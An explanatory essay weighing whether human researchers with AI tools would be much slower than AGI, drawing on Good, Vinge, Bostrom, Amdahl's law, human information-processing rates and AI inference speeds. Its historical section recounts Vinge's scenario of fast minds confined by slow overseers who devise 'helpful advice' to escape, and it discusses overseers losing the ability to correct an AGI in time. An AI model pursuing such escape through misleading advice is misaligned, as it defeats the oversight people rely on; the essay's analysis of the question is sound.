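# The speed argument: would human researchers with AI tools be much slower than AGI?

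## The argument and the terms it uses

The speed argument holds that a researcher with AI tools would still be slower than an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the same tools, because biology limits how fast people think and act. It concerns intellectual work, above all scientific research. AGI here means an AI system that can do the intellectual work of a skilled person in nearly every field, including research. Proponents usually infer that people could not keep up with an AGI's research or keep control of the system.

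The argument matters in practice because some opponents of AGI want to give scientists better tools instead of building it. *Keep The Future Human* argues that the world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, and that powerful tools would let them advance much faster without "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". The essay grants that cures for disease would take longer to arrive than with AGI, and it counts the delay as a real drawback. The two sides can therefore agree that people with tools would be slower, but they still need to settle how much slower and whether the delay is worth it.

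### The steps of the argument

1. People think, read, speak and act at a pace that biology sets, and AI tools leave that pace as it is.
2. Tools speed up only the work outside the head. A program can search the literature or run a calculation in a fraction of the old time, but the researcher still has to choose the problem, take in the result and decide what to do next.
3. An AGI can use the same tools, and it does the choosing, taking in and deciding at machine speed.
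4. As the tools get faster, the person therefore becomes the slow step, and an AGI working without people finishes the same research much sooner.
5. People therefore lose the ability to follow what the AGI is doing and to correct it in time.

Steps 1 to 4 are about research speed. Step 5 is about control and does not follow from them alone. Sandberg (2018), in an analysis of what makes speed valuable, pointed out that speed often matters because it puts one event before another, as when a doctor diagnoses and treats a condition before it becomes serious. Similarly, an overseer has to correct an AI system before the damage occurs, and even a slow overseer can do this if the system has to wait for approval or if the damage takes a long time to develop.

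The argument also assumes that an AGI would work quickly. The definition of AGI does not require this, so how fast AI systems run has to be measured. A program that could do any researcher's job, but took a month to do what a person does in a week, would still be an AGI, and the argument would fail for it.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that machines could leave people behind is older than the emphasis on speed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, often dated to 1965, Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It depends mainly on skill at design, and speed plays only a minor part. In a sentence quoted in organism.earth's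 online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he expected electronic pulses to repeat perhaps a million times faster than those of the brain, but thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing an enormous number of things at once. A machine with fast parts could still think slowly if each thought needed a vast number of operations.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied speed to control in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that, given some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely hit on "helpful advice" that would also set them free.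 At that ratio, a year for the prisoners is about half a minute for the masters, who would hardly have begun to consider one piece of advice before the prisoners had spent years on the next. But Vinge stipulated the factor of a million, and his example doesn't cover masters who are ten times slower, or who decline to act on advice they have not had time to understand.

Vinge himself thought that more than speed mattered. He called a human-equivalent mind on a faster clock "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought someone might build a human-equivalent machine on weak hardware that would think slowly, though he found this far-fetched. Under the name "intelligence amplification", he recommended research on teams of people and computers, including teams that would enter chess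 tournaments, and he judged this a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. In 1993 he remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum reference entry *Speed superintelligence*, which refers to the book, defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to think as the original brain did, running on a fast computer. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's best-known figures. An emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human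 speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom supported the possibility of such speeds by comparing neurons with electronic components.

The arithmetic is sound. A four-hour afternoon at ten thousand times human speed comes to 40,000 hours, or more than four years without sleep. But this applies only to a thesis that a student could write without leaving the desk. A chemist whose reactions run overnight would not finish in an afternoon at any speed of thought. An example in the same passage illustrates this limit, though Bostrom used it for a different purpose. A fast mind would have to wait what seems like several hours for a dropped teacup to reach the carpet.

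### The reply that people will keep up

People might keep up with an AGI by adopting its discoveries. Contributors to the forum LessWrong, where many of the arguments about superhuman AI took shape, debated this in November 2011. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011) collected objections to Good's idea with a short answer to each, and took this one from another contributor, rwallace. According to rwallace, humans pulled away from the other animals because genetic innovations mostly do not pass between species, but engineers routinely copy one another's technology, so no small group should be able to accelerate away from everyone else.

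The answer was that engineers cannot take a powerful algorithm out of an AI system and install it in their own brains, and that an AGI improving itself might not share what it found. The first point is about speed, but the second is about secrecy and assumes that people have already lost some control over the system.

The commenter faul_sname was not persuaded. He thought brains might eventually be engineered, since it should be possible to replace a neuron with a circuit that does the same thing and then alter the circuit. More practically, he argued that people can benefit from tools without installing anything in their brains. A dictionary helps someone do better on a vocabulary test, a calculator makes arithmetic tests trivial, and mathematical software would do much the same to current tests of mathematics and logic. Users don't have to understand how a tool works to benefit from it,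 and he saw no reason why that would change once the tool was smarter than its user.

That is true, and it is consistent with the speed argument. The dictionary example shows that a person with a tool does better than a person without one. The speed argument instead compares a person with the tool to a machine with the same tool, and the example gives no evidence for either side of that comparison. It also shows that the tool helps a person get more right, which does not necessarily mean the person finishes sooner.

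Another commenter, Vaniver, gave a more relevant example, a medical version of Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year. A doctor sees patients one at a time, but a program could learn from every patient in a country and so learn to recognise rare diseases that a single doctor might never see. A human doctor could not use the same methods, because people cannot take in experience at that rate. Yet Vaniver expected people with tools to outperform tools alone in creative fields, and he called this the interesting case for an intelligence explosion. Research is at least partly creative, so the exchange left open whether human researchers with AI tools would be much slower than AGI.

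Further down lukeprog's thread, faul_sname argued for the other side that a person using a computer has to translate a thought into a programming language, type it, and then read the result off a screen. A machine mind could skip the typing and the reading. A third commenter, Logos01, objected that such direct access was not guaranteed, and that the first human-level systems might well be slower than people, as simulations of neurons were at the time. Someone else added that the connection between people and computers could also be improved. These were disagreements about facts, and nobody in the 2011 thread had the measurements to settle them.

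### Faster, more, or better

Vinge's prisoner gets through a chain of thoughts quickly, while Vaniver's medical program gets through many patients at once. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, on the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, illustrate the difference with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

Serial speed is how fast one mind or program gets through steps that must follow one another. In a bakery, it determines how long one cake takes. The eggs have to go in before the cake goes into the oven, and extra bakers don't change that. Throughput is the work that all the workers, or all the copies of a program, do together per unit of time, such as the number of cakes the bakery makes in a day. Ten bakers with ten ovens can have ten times the throughput of one, but the first cake still takes just as long. Quality is how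 good the result is. Working faster doesn't improve a cake made from a poor recipe, which was also Vinge's point about the dog.

The same notes apply the distinction to looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find the answer ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one of them would, depending on who got lucky. According to the notes, it follows that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, because it can take the group's tasks in turn. The reverse does not hold when a task's steps depend on one another.

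A human research community has millions of researchers, and tools can raise the throughput of all of them. But according to the speed argument, neither tools nor more colleagues can increase the serial speed of each researcher's own thinking. How much this slows them relative to an AGI depends on how much of research is a chain of dependent thoughts, and on what else the chain contains.

### Amdahl's law

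Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, is the rule that the part of a job that nobody accelerates limits the speed-up of the whole. Speed-up means the old wall-clock time divided by the new, and wall-clock time is time as it passes for people, whatever number of steps a machine takes in it. If p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is the factor by which it gets faster, then the speed-up S is

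S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new time as a share of the old time. It equals the part that was not accelerated plus what remains of the accelerated part.

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, 20 of which were a person's own thinking, and tools can now do the other 80 days' work 50 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 1.6, so the project takes 21.6 days, a speed-up of about 4.6 times. Faster tools would add little, because the person's 20 days limit the speed-up to 5 times. An AGI that did all of the work 50 times faster would finish in 2 days, about 11 times faster than the person with tools.

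Suppose now that 10 of the 100 days are spent waiting for a culture to grow or a machine to finish its run, and that nobody can shorten this wait. The person's part is still 20 days, and the tools' part is 70. The person with tools needs 10 + 20 + 1.4 = 31.4 days, a speed-up of 3.2. The AGI shortens everything except the wait and needs 11.8 days, a speed-up of 8.5. The wait therefore reduces the AGI's lead from about 11-fold to 2.7-fold.

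Waiting also limits how much the AGI's lead grows as machines get faster. If the AGI and the tools both ran 1,000 times faster instead of 50, the lead would grow to about 200-fold with no waiting. With ten days of waiting, it would rise only from 2.7-fold to just under 3-fold, and no further speedup would take it past 3. Claims of a large gap therefore depend more on how little of research is waiting than on how fast machines think.

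These shares are invented, and the answer depends on them. Evidence on how long experiments take, and on how people with AI tools perform compared with AI alone, can help estimate the real shares. The formula also simplifies the job by treating its parts as if they came one after another. A researcher can read one result while the tools work on the next, or run several projects at once. Running several projects at once raises her throughput, but each project still takes as long as before.

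The person's share can also be cut below 20 days. Suppose that, in the version with waiting, she hands 15 days of that work to the tools and keeps 5 for the decisions she cares about most. The project then takes 16.7 days, a speed-up of 6, and the AGI's lead falls to 1.4-fold. But the tools would now do three quarters of the thinking she used to do, which makes them much more like an AGI, and she would know less about how the project reached its result.

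## Biological limits on human thinking and action

The speed argument starts from the claim that biology limits how fast humans can think. Neuroscientists and psychologists have measured the speed of single nerve cells, simple reactions and skilled work. These speeds differ so much that the argument depends on which one limits research.

### From nerve cells to keystrokes

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fires only a few spikes per second, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how much information people can process. The cells that send signals from the eye to the brain can average about 50 spikes per second under strong stimulation. According to textbooks, spikes travel at speeds from about 1 metre per second in thin, bare nerve fibres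 to about 100 metres per second in thick fibres with a fatty sheath called myelin.

Nerve signals are very slow compared with signals in a computer chip, but their travel time doesn't account for most of the time a person takes to react. At 100 metres per second, a nerve signal covers the metre from head to hand in 10 milliseconds. Pressing the right key out of several takes hundreds of milliseconds, most of which a person spends recognising the cue and choosing what to do.

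In 1952 the psychologist William Hick had people respond to whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each doubling of the options added roughly the same delay. Each doubling adds one bit, the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A year later Ray Hyman repeated the experiment, measuring the choices in bits, and found that people gained information at a steady 5 bits per second, or about 200 milliseconds per bit. But the delay depends heavily on the task. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) found that each extra bit of surprise added only 32 milliseconds when the order of the signals followed a hidden network.

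Reading, speaking and typing speeds matter more for research. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, according to earlier work cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Zheng and Meister put the recommended pace for a spoken lesson at 160 words per minute and the speed of an advanced typist at 120. At these speeds, a 10,000-word scientific paper takes about 42 minutes to read, an hour to read aloud and 83 minutes to type out. Speed readers can reach 700 words per minute, but they understand less.

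### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister put such activities on one scale by asking how many different things a person could do in the next second, and how far the task narrows them down. In symbols, the information I in someone's behaviour is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, which measures how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do next. For actions with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far, and it counts as noise. If a typist strikes a key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91, the text is the same, so the difference adds nothing to I. When someone performs a task without errors, H(A|C) is zero and all of H(A) counts toward I.

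The calculation for typing goes as follows.

1. An advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, which is 2 words per second.
2. At 5 characters per word, that makes 10 keystrokes per second.
3. Each character of English carries only about 1 bit, because the preceding text makes the next letter easy to guess.
4. Ten keystrokes at 1 bit each come to 10 bits per second.

Step 3 has the largest effect on the answer. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry nearly 5 bits and the total would approach 50. But typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, so they evidently depend on the predictability of real text.

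Zheng and Meister ran no new experiments for the comparison. They collected published measurements and competition records and converted them to the same unit.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
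| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

"About 10" is therefore a round number for estimates that span a tenfold range, and some others fall below it. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at 3 to 4 bits per second. The reading figure looks high. It is based on how many letters the eye covers at each pause. Ordinary reading, at 238 words per minute and 5 characters per word, would give only about 20 bits per second.

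The Rubik's cube result helps show that slow fingers are not the cause. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. The record holder looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second, and then took slightly longer to solve it blindfolded. If hands were the bottleneck, looking should have been much quicker than solving. When asked what critics might say in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister answered that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

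Far more information enters the senses than comes out as behaviour. One of the eye's colour-sensitive cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has some 6 million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. That is more than 100 million times the roughly 10 bits per second that come out as behaviour. The ratio shrinks when researchers measure further along the pathway. *Vision* (2025) compares about one megabyte per second leaving the retina with about 40 bits per second that people recognise, a ratio of around 200,000. But only the rate at the end of the pathway matters for the speed argument, and the two estimates of it, 10 and 40 bits per second, differ much less than the ratios do.

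Why people are so slow remains unclear. Zheng and Meister reject the idea that neurons are too crude, since a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. They think a large part of the gap arises because the senses process thousands of things in parallel, while deliberate thought follows one line at a time. Their evolutionary explanation is that the first nervous systems steered animals towards food, and an animal can only be in one place and go one way at a time. Thinking may have inherited that machinery along with its limit. Psychologists often say that thoughts compete for a scarce resource in the brain, but Zheng and Meister found no convincing proposal for what the resource is. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex.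 *Vision* attributes the bottleneck to energy instead, because the brain uses 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest.

### Objections to the figure

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025). According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei had told The New York Times in 2024 that including unconscious signals would give a far higher rate, though he found the case for conscious tasks convincing. Similarly, Matt Angle of Paradromics, a brain-implant company, accepted a bottleneck below 50 bits per second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, but estimated that describing the body's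 posture alone takes about 465.

Zheng and Meister had already answered part of this objection. They considered whether people learn a great deal unconsciously from what they see, and used an experiment on kittens to argue that people don't. The kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their brains adapted to a world where lines ran within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180. Even perfect adaptation to that change amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a reasonable answer about learning, but it doesn't apply to keeping one's balance or steering a pipette, where Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection still holds. Their concession about deliberate thought matters more for research, because planning an experiment and interpreting the result are deliberate.

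The estimate of 39 bits per second for speech is four times the headline rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because the speech estimate counts information in the sounds of speech and includes much of the redundancy that the typing calculation removes. Word-level estimates are lower. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives the 39 alongside an estimate of about 13 by Bergey and DeDeo. Zheng and Meister also get about 13 for a spoken lesson, at 1 bit per character.

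Silent thought is harder to measure, since a method based on behaviour cannot count thoughts that never affect behaviour. The nearest thing to a test is the game Twenty Questions. A player who thinks of one item out of about a million makes a choice worth 20 bits in a few seconds, so the rate is again 10 bits per second or less. But recalling an object is very different from working out a proof. A mathematician who thinks for a week and then answers "yes" has produced one bit, however much thinking she did. The figure of 10 bits per second measures how fast people can take in material and act on it, not how long a piece of reasoning takes, and the speed argument depends on both.

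### One decision at a time

Better evidence on the order of thoughts comes from experiments on the psychological refractory period, the delay that occurs when people respond to two things in quick succession. The psychologist Harold Pashler did much of this work and reviewed it in 1994. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low, then sees a letter and presses a matching key. The person responds to the letter at normal speed if it comes a full second after the tone, but more slowly if it comes almost immediately.

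Suppose that each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive, 200 to choose a response and 100 to carry it out, and that the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone. The person has recognised the letter at 150 milliseconds but can't start choosing a response to it until 300, when the choice about the tone is finished. They therefore press the key at 600 milliseconds, instead of the 450 it would take without the wait. These times are invented, but they illustrate how Pashler and others located the bottleneck. Making the letter fainter, so that it takes 50 milliseconds longer to recognise, does not delay the response, because the extra time falls within the wait. If choosing the right key takes 100 milliseconds longer, the response comes 100 milliseconds later. People can therefore perceive one thing while deciding about another, but they make the two decisions one after the other.

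Practice can shorten the delay considerably when both tasks are simple and never change, but research decisions are rarely like that. Keypresses are also very different from judgements that take hours, though evidence from chess suggests a similar limit. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) gives the everyday example of someone who can walk, listen to music and look around at the same time but cannot consciously solve two simple maths problems in parallel. A researcher who starts ten programs at once still has to think about their results one by one.

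### Sleep, training and copying

Most people cannot think hard for all their waking hours, and tired people react more slowly and make more mistakes. A machine that thought no faster than a person but never stopped would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a person working a 40-hour week. Colleagues could cover the remaining hours in shifts, but each would first have to learn what the last one had been thinking.

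A scientist usually completes a doctorate in their late twenties or early thirties, after more than twenty years of education, and cannot transfer what they have learned directly to a newcomer. Xie and Alanwar write that information can pass between two brains only through what one person does and the other perceives, which in practice mostly means talking, writing and demonstrating. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer that in about five minutes. The 10-bit rate is disputed, and the total excludes unconscious learning, but the same connection could transfer even a hundred times as much in less than a day.

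Physical skill is especially hard to transfer. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) considers imposing one pianist's brain activity on another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which developed together over years of practice. An AI system also needs training, but its developers can copy the trained program as a file. If a field needed a thousand more human experts, training them would take decades from childhood, or years if they came from neighbouring fields.

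### Which limits tools can relieve

Besides speeding up calculation and literature searches, tools can make up for limited memory. People can hold only about seven items in immediate memory, but they can write down the rest. Typing takes up so little of research that speeding it up hardly matters. A researcher who types 120 words per minute and writes 1,000 words in a day spends just over eight minutes typing and most of the remaining time deciding what to write.

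A summary saves much more time. A 500-word summary of the 10,000-word paper takes about two minutes to read instead of 42, but the reader sees only what the tool included and can check that selection only by going back to the paper. Scientific papers are already summaries. Xie and Alanwar observe that papers leave out failed experiments and technical detail because human readers couldn't take it all in. They report tests in which researchers replaced the paper with a package that kept the evidence and the record of what had been tried. Accuracy on questions about the work rose from 72.4 to 93.7 per cent, and success at reproducing it rose from 57.4 to 64.4 per cent. A machine that reads quickly could use the whole package, but a person would need a summary of it.

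A person using AI tools still has to understand an argument, judge whether it is right and decide what to do about it, unless she lets the tool do these things and accepts its answer. Tools can speed up these steps by changing what she has to think about. Mathematicians, for example, name a long construction and afterwards think about the name. In Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, the length of a definition grows exponentially with its depth when every name is replaced by its definition, but stays roughly constant when the names are used. Chess masters similarly remember a position as a few familiar groups of pieces. Good notation can therefore speed up thinking by letting each decision cover much more material, even though it doesn't raise the number of decisions per second. But notation takes time to learn, and an AGI could use it too.

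### Brain-computer interfaces

Some people hope to remove the limit by connecting brains to computers. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, or stimulates it, without going through the hands, voice or senses. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth connection that would let people live in symbiosis with AI, because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at only about 10 bits per second, and suggest he could use a telephone instead. If forming the thought is the slow step, a faster connection would help little.

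Existing brain–computer interfaces are slower than speech. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports implants that decode attempted speech at 62 and 78 words per minute, compared with about 160 in natural conversation. These implants greatly help people who cannot speak, but their speed gives no one else a reason to have surgery. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, users selected targets at less than 0.5 bits per second with the Brainfingers interface and roughly 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse.

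These results reflect current engineering and will probably improve, so they do not establish an upper limit. One kind of device is limited by the brain itself. It flashes a grid of 36 characters and detects the brain's response to the one the user wants. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates that this response sets a minimum of 1.5 to 3 seconds per selection. A language model can reduce the number of selections by guessing the rest of a word, but it cannot make the brain respond sooner.

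Jiang expects real gains from better interfaces, especially where they bypass damaged nerves or correct errors, but doubts that people will form intentions many times faster just because more electrodes are recording. A system could also pick up words that a user was only considering, so the user would have to spend time confirming what she meant. Jiang treats the speed of silent thought as an open question, however, and does not rule out writing factual knowledge into the brain. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the speed limit, and added that nobody really knows why it exists. It is hard to be sure that the limit is permanent without knowing its cause. The evidence does support the view that faster input and output alone would not remove it.

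### What slow brains do well

The brain still does a lot of work per second. The primary visual cortex alone has about 10,000 modules working in parallel, and a practised scientist who glances at a graph and sees that something is wrong relies on a great deal of processing that she cannot report. A machine may therefore need many fast steps to reproduce the work behind one slow conscious step.

People also learn from little data. By the age of 20, according to Xie and Alanwar, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, which is a thousand to a hundred thousand times less than the text used to train a large language model. A machine can make up for this by reading faster when the text already exists, but not when each new example comes from an experiment that takes a week. If a person could see the pattern after five such experiments and a machine needed fifty, run one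 after another, the person would finish in five weeks and the machine in almost a year, however fast it thought between experiments.

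## How fast AI systems run

### Neurons and transistors

The best-known estimate of how fast a machine could think compares neurons with transistors, the switches that make up computer chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and explained it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* on the book's website.

1. A transistor can switch on and off billions of times per second. One billion will do for the sum.
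2. Even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times per second.
3. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one spike. It can then get through a million spikes' worth of work in a row each second.
4. A million divided by 100 is 10,000, so the machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

The 1,000 operations are only those that must run one after another. If each spike also needed a million transistors working in parallel, the machine would have to be larger but not slower.

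On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they use the figure to show what physics permits, not to predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. A circuit that recorded only whether each neuron was firing could run at transistor speed, but they accept that it probably couldn't do a brain's work, since real spikes rise and fade at different speeds and a hard-wired circuit can't learn. They therefore allow 1,000 steps per spike, which they consider very generous. The allowance covers the signal a spike carries but not the computation that decides whether the neuron fires. There is no agreed figure for that computation, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series.

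The estimate is reasonable if read this way, but it describes a machine that nobody has built. Today's AI systems run on chips that spend much of their time fetching data, so a transistor's switching speed is a poor predictor of how long a system takes to produce a word.

### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked at Epoch, made this point before the book came out, in the blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), whose clocks tick about a billion times per second, but a GPU can do little useful work in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 GPU, a read from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers called matrices, and the A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest such multiplication.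 One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

A typical large model has about 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two multiplications in sequence, because the second uses the result of the first. That makes 200 multiplications per token, the unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

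The model has to finish one token before it can start the next, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Erdil concluded that this was why nobody offered large models at much higher speeds. He noted that 50 tokens per second was not far from human reading speed.

The limit applies to one reply at a time. A chip can work on many people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds, because their replies don't depend on one another. In a later paper, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gave a formula that explains why this costs so little. For a model on a single GPU,

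time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

N is the number of parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model, and p is the number of bytes each one occupies. B is how many bytes the chip can read from memory per second, C is how many arithmetic operations it can do per second, and b is the number of requests it handles together. The first term is the time to read the whole model from memory, which the chip must do for every token and which takes equally long for any b. The second term is the time to do the arithmetic, which grows with b. The two terms are equal when b = pC/2B. An H100, the GPU that followed the A100, can do about 990 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so with two bytes per parameter it can serve about 300 short requests together as fast as it can serve one.

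Splitting the model across several GPUs makes each reply faster, because each chip has less to read. But the chips have to exchange results after every step, and these exchanges take longer as the group grows. In Erdil's simplified version, with G chips,

time per token = 2nt(√G − 1) + pN/(GB)

Here n is the number of exchanges per token and t is the time for a signal to pass between neighbouring chips, about a microsecond. A model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers needs about 320 exchanges. On H100s the formula gives 156 tokens per second with 8 chips, 236 with 26, and 162 with 100, so adding chips beyond 26 makes the reply slower. Erdil checked the formula against the market and found that the fastest GPU service for Llama 3 70B, a model of this size, reached about 150 tokens per second in 2024.

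So 50 tokens per second was never a hard limit, even on GPUs. Erdil's broader point is better supported, because memory and communication between chips limit how fast AI systems run, and both are far slower than a transistor.

Erdil's post also compared total computing capacity, which he thought was a better measure than clock speed. By the estimate he used, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second on 20 watts, about as many as an H100 does on 700 watts. A leading model needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, so hardware with the brain's capacity could have run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He therefore concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. A commenter answered that a machine might produce the same thoughts as a brain with far fewer operations.

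### Replies about hardware

An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that specialised hardware could avoid the delays. A chip with a separate multiplying circuit for each of the 175 billion connections in a model the size of GPT-3 would never have to fetch them from memory. The engineer estimated that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and that the model could run about a million times faster than the brain. Erdil objected that a machine with a brain's 10¹⁵ connections would cover about 2 square kilometres, and that light would take too long to cross that area for the machine's parts to stay synchronised at high speed. The engineer answered that designers would spread the model over thousands of optically linked chips, each passing its results to the next.

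The engineer didn't expect anyone to build such a system soon. The same chips earn far more when many users share them at lower speed. The models of the time also went wrong within minutes, so running them a million times faster would only have produced the mistakes sooner.

In another reply, a commenter suggested that engineers could run the brain's computations much faster by using more energy, since a computer processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01. There is probably a lot of room for such a speedup, although a litre of circuitry at the processor's power density would draw a megawatt and need to be cooled.

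Developers can also use smaller models. A model with fewer layers takes fewer steps per token, and Erdil agreed that this makes it faster, but the output gets worse. GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than GPT-4, yet he thought GPT-4 was faster at any hard task.

### Speeds and prices in 2025 and 2026

AI Driven Office's *AI Model Comparison* (2026) lists the speeds and prices of many models as of March 2026, and a companion page covers Mercury 2, which drafts many tokens at once. Two newsletter articles from DeepLearning.AI, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, give figures for later models. The fastest entries below run on chips from Cerebras. Their speeds are company figures from OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* and SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new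 open-model* (2025).

| Model | Tokens per second | Dollars per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 3.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model | 318 | 1.50 |
| GLM 4.7 on Cerebras | 538 | 2.75 |
| Mercury 2 | 655 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | – |
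| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small model | over 1,000 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras | about 3,000 | – |

The standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol is calculated from OpenAI's statement that Ultrafast is up to 14 times faster. Advertised speeds can be too high. For example, Mercury 2's maker claims 1,009 tokens per second, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured about 655.

Several of the largest models still run at close to Erdil's 50 tokens per second. But the two GPT-5.6 Sol entries are the same model, and Cerebras (2026) reports that it changed neither the model's parameters nor its numerical precision. A GPU keeps the parameters in separate memory chips and has to move them to the processor for every token. Cerebras makes one chip from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips, and stores the parameters next to its 900,000 processing cores. GPT-5.6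 Sol doesn't fit on one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. OpenAI later extended the service to larger and newer models, including its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*.

### What speed costs

Companies choose how fast to serve a model, and customers can pay for more speed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, the first fast mode for Claude, on Opus 4.6, ran 2.5 times faster for up to six times the price. By September 2026 the premium had fallen, with Anthropic charging $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5 at standard speed and $40 for up to 2.5 times the speed. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, GPT-5.6 Sol is also available at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price.

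Erdil's formula explains part of the premium. To reply faster, a provider has to give each user a larger share of the hardware, and in his simplified model the fastest possible service costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest. A company with an urgent research problem could therefore pay to run its AGI well above the usual speed, but it could also pay for the same speed in its human researchers' tools.

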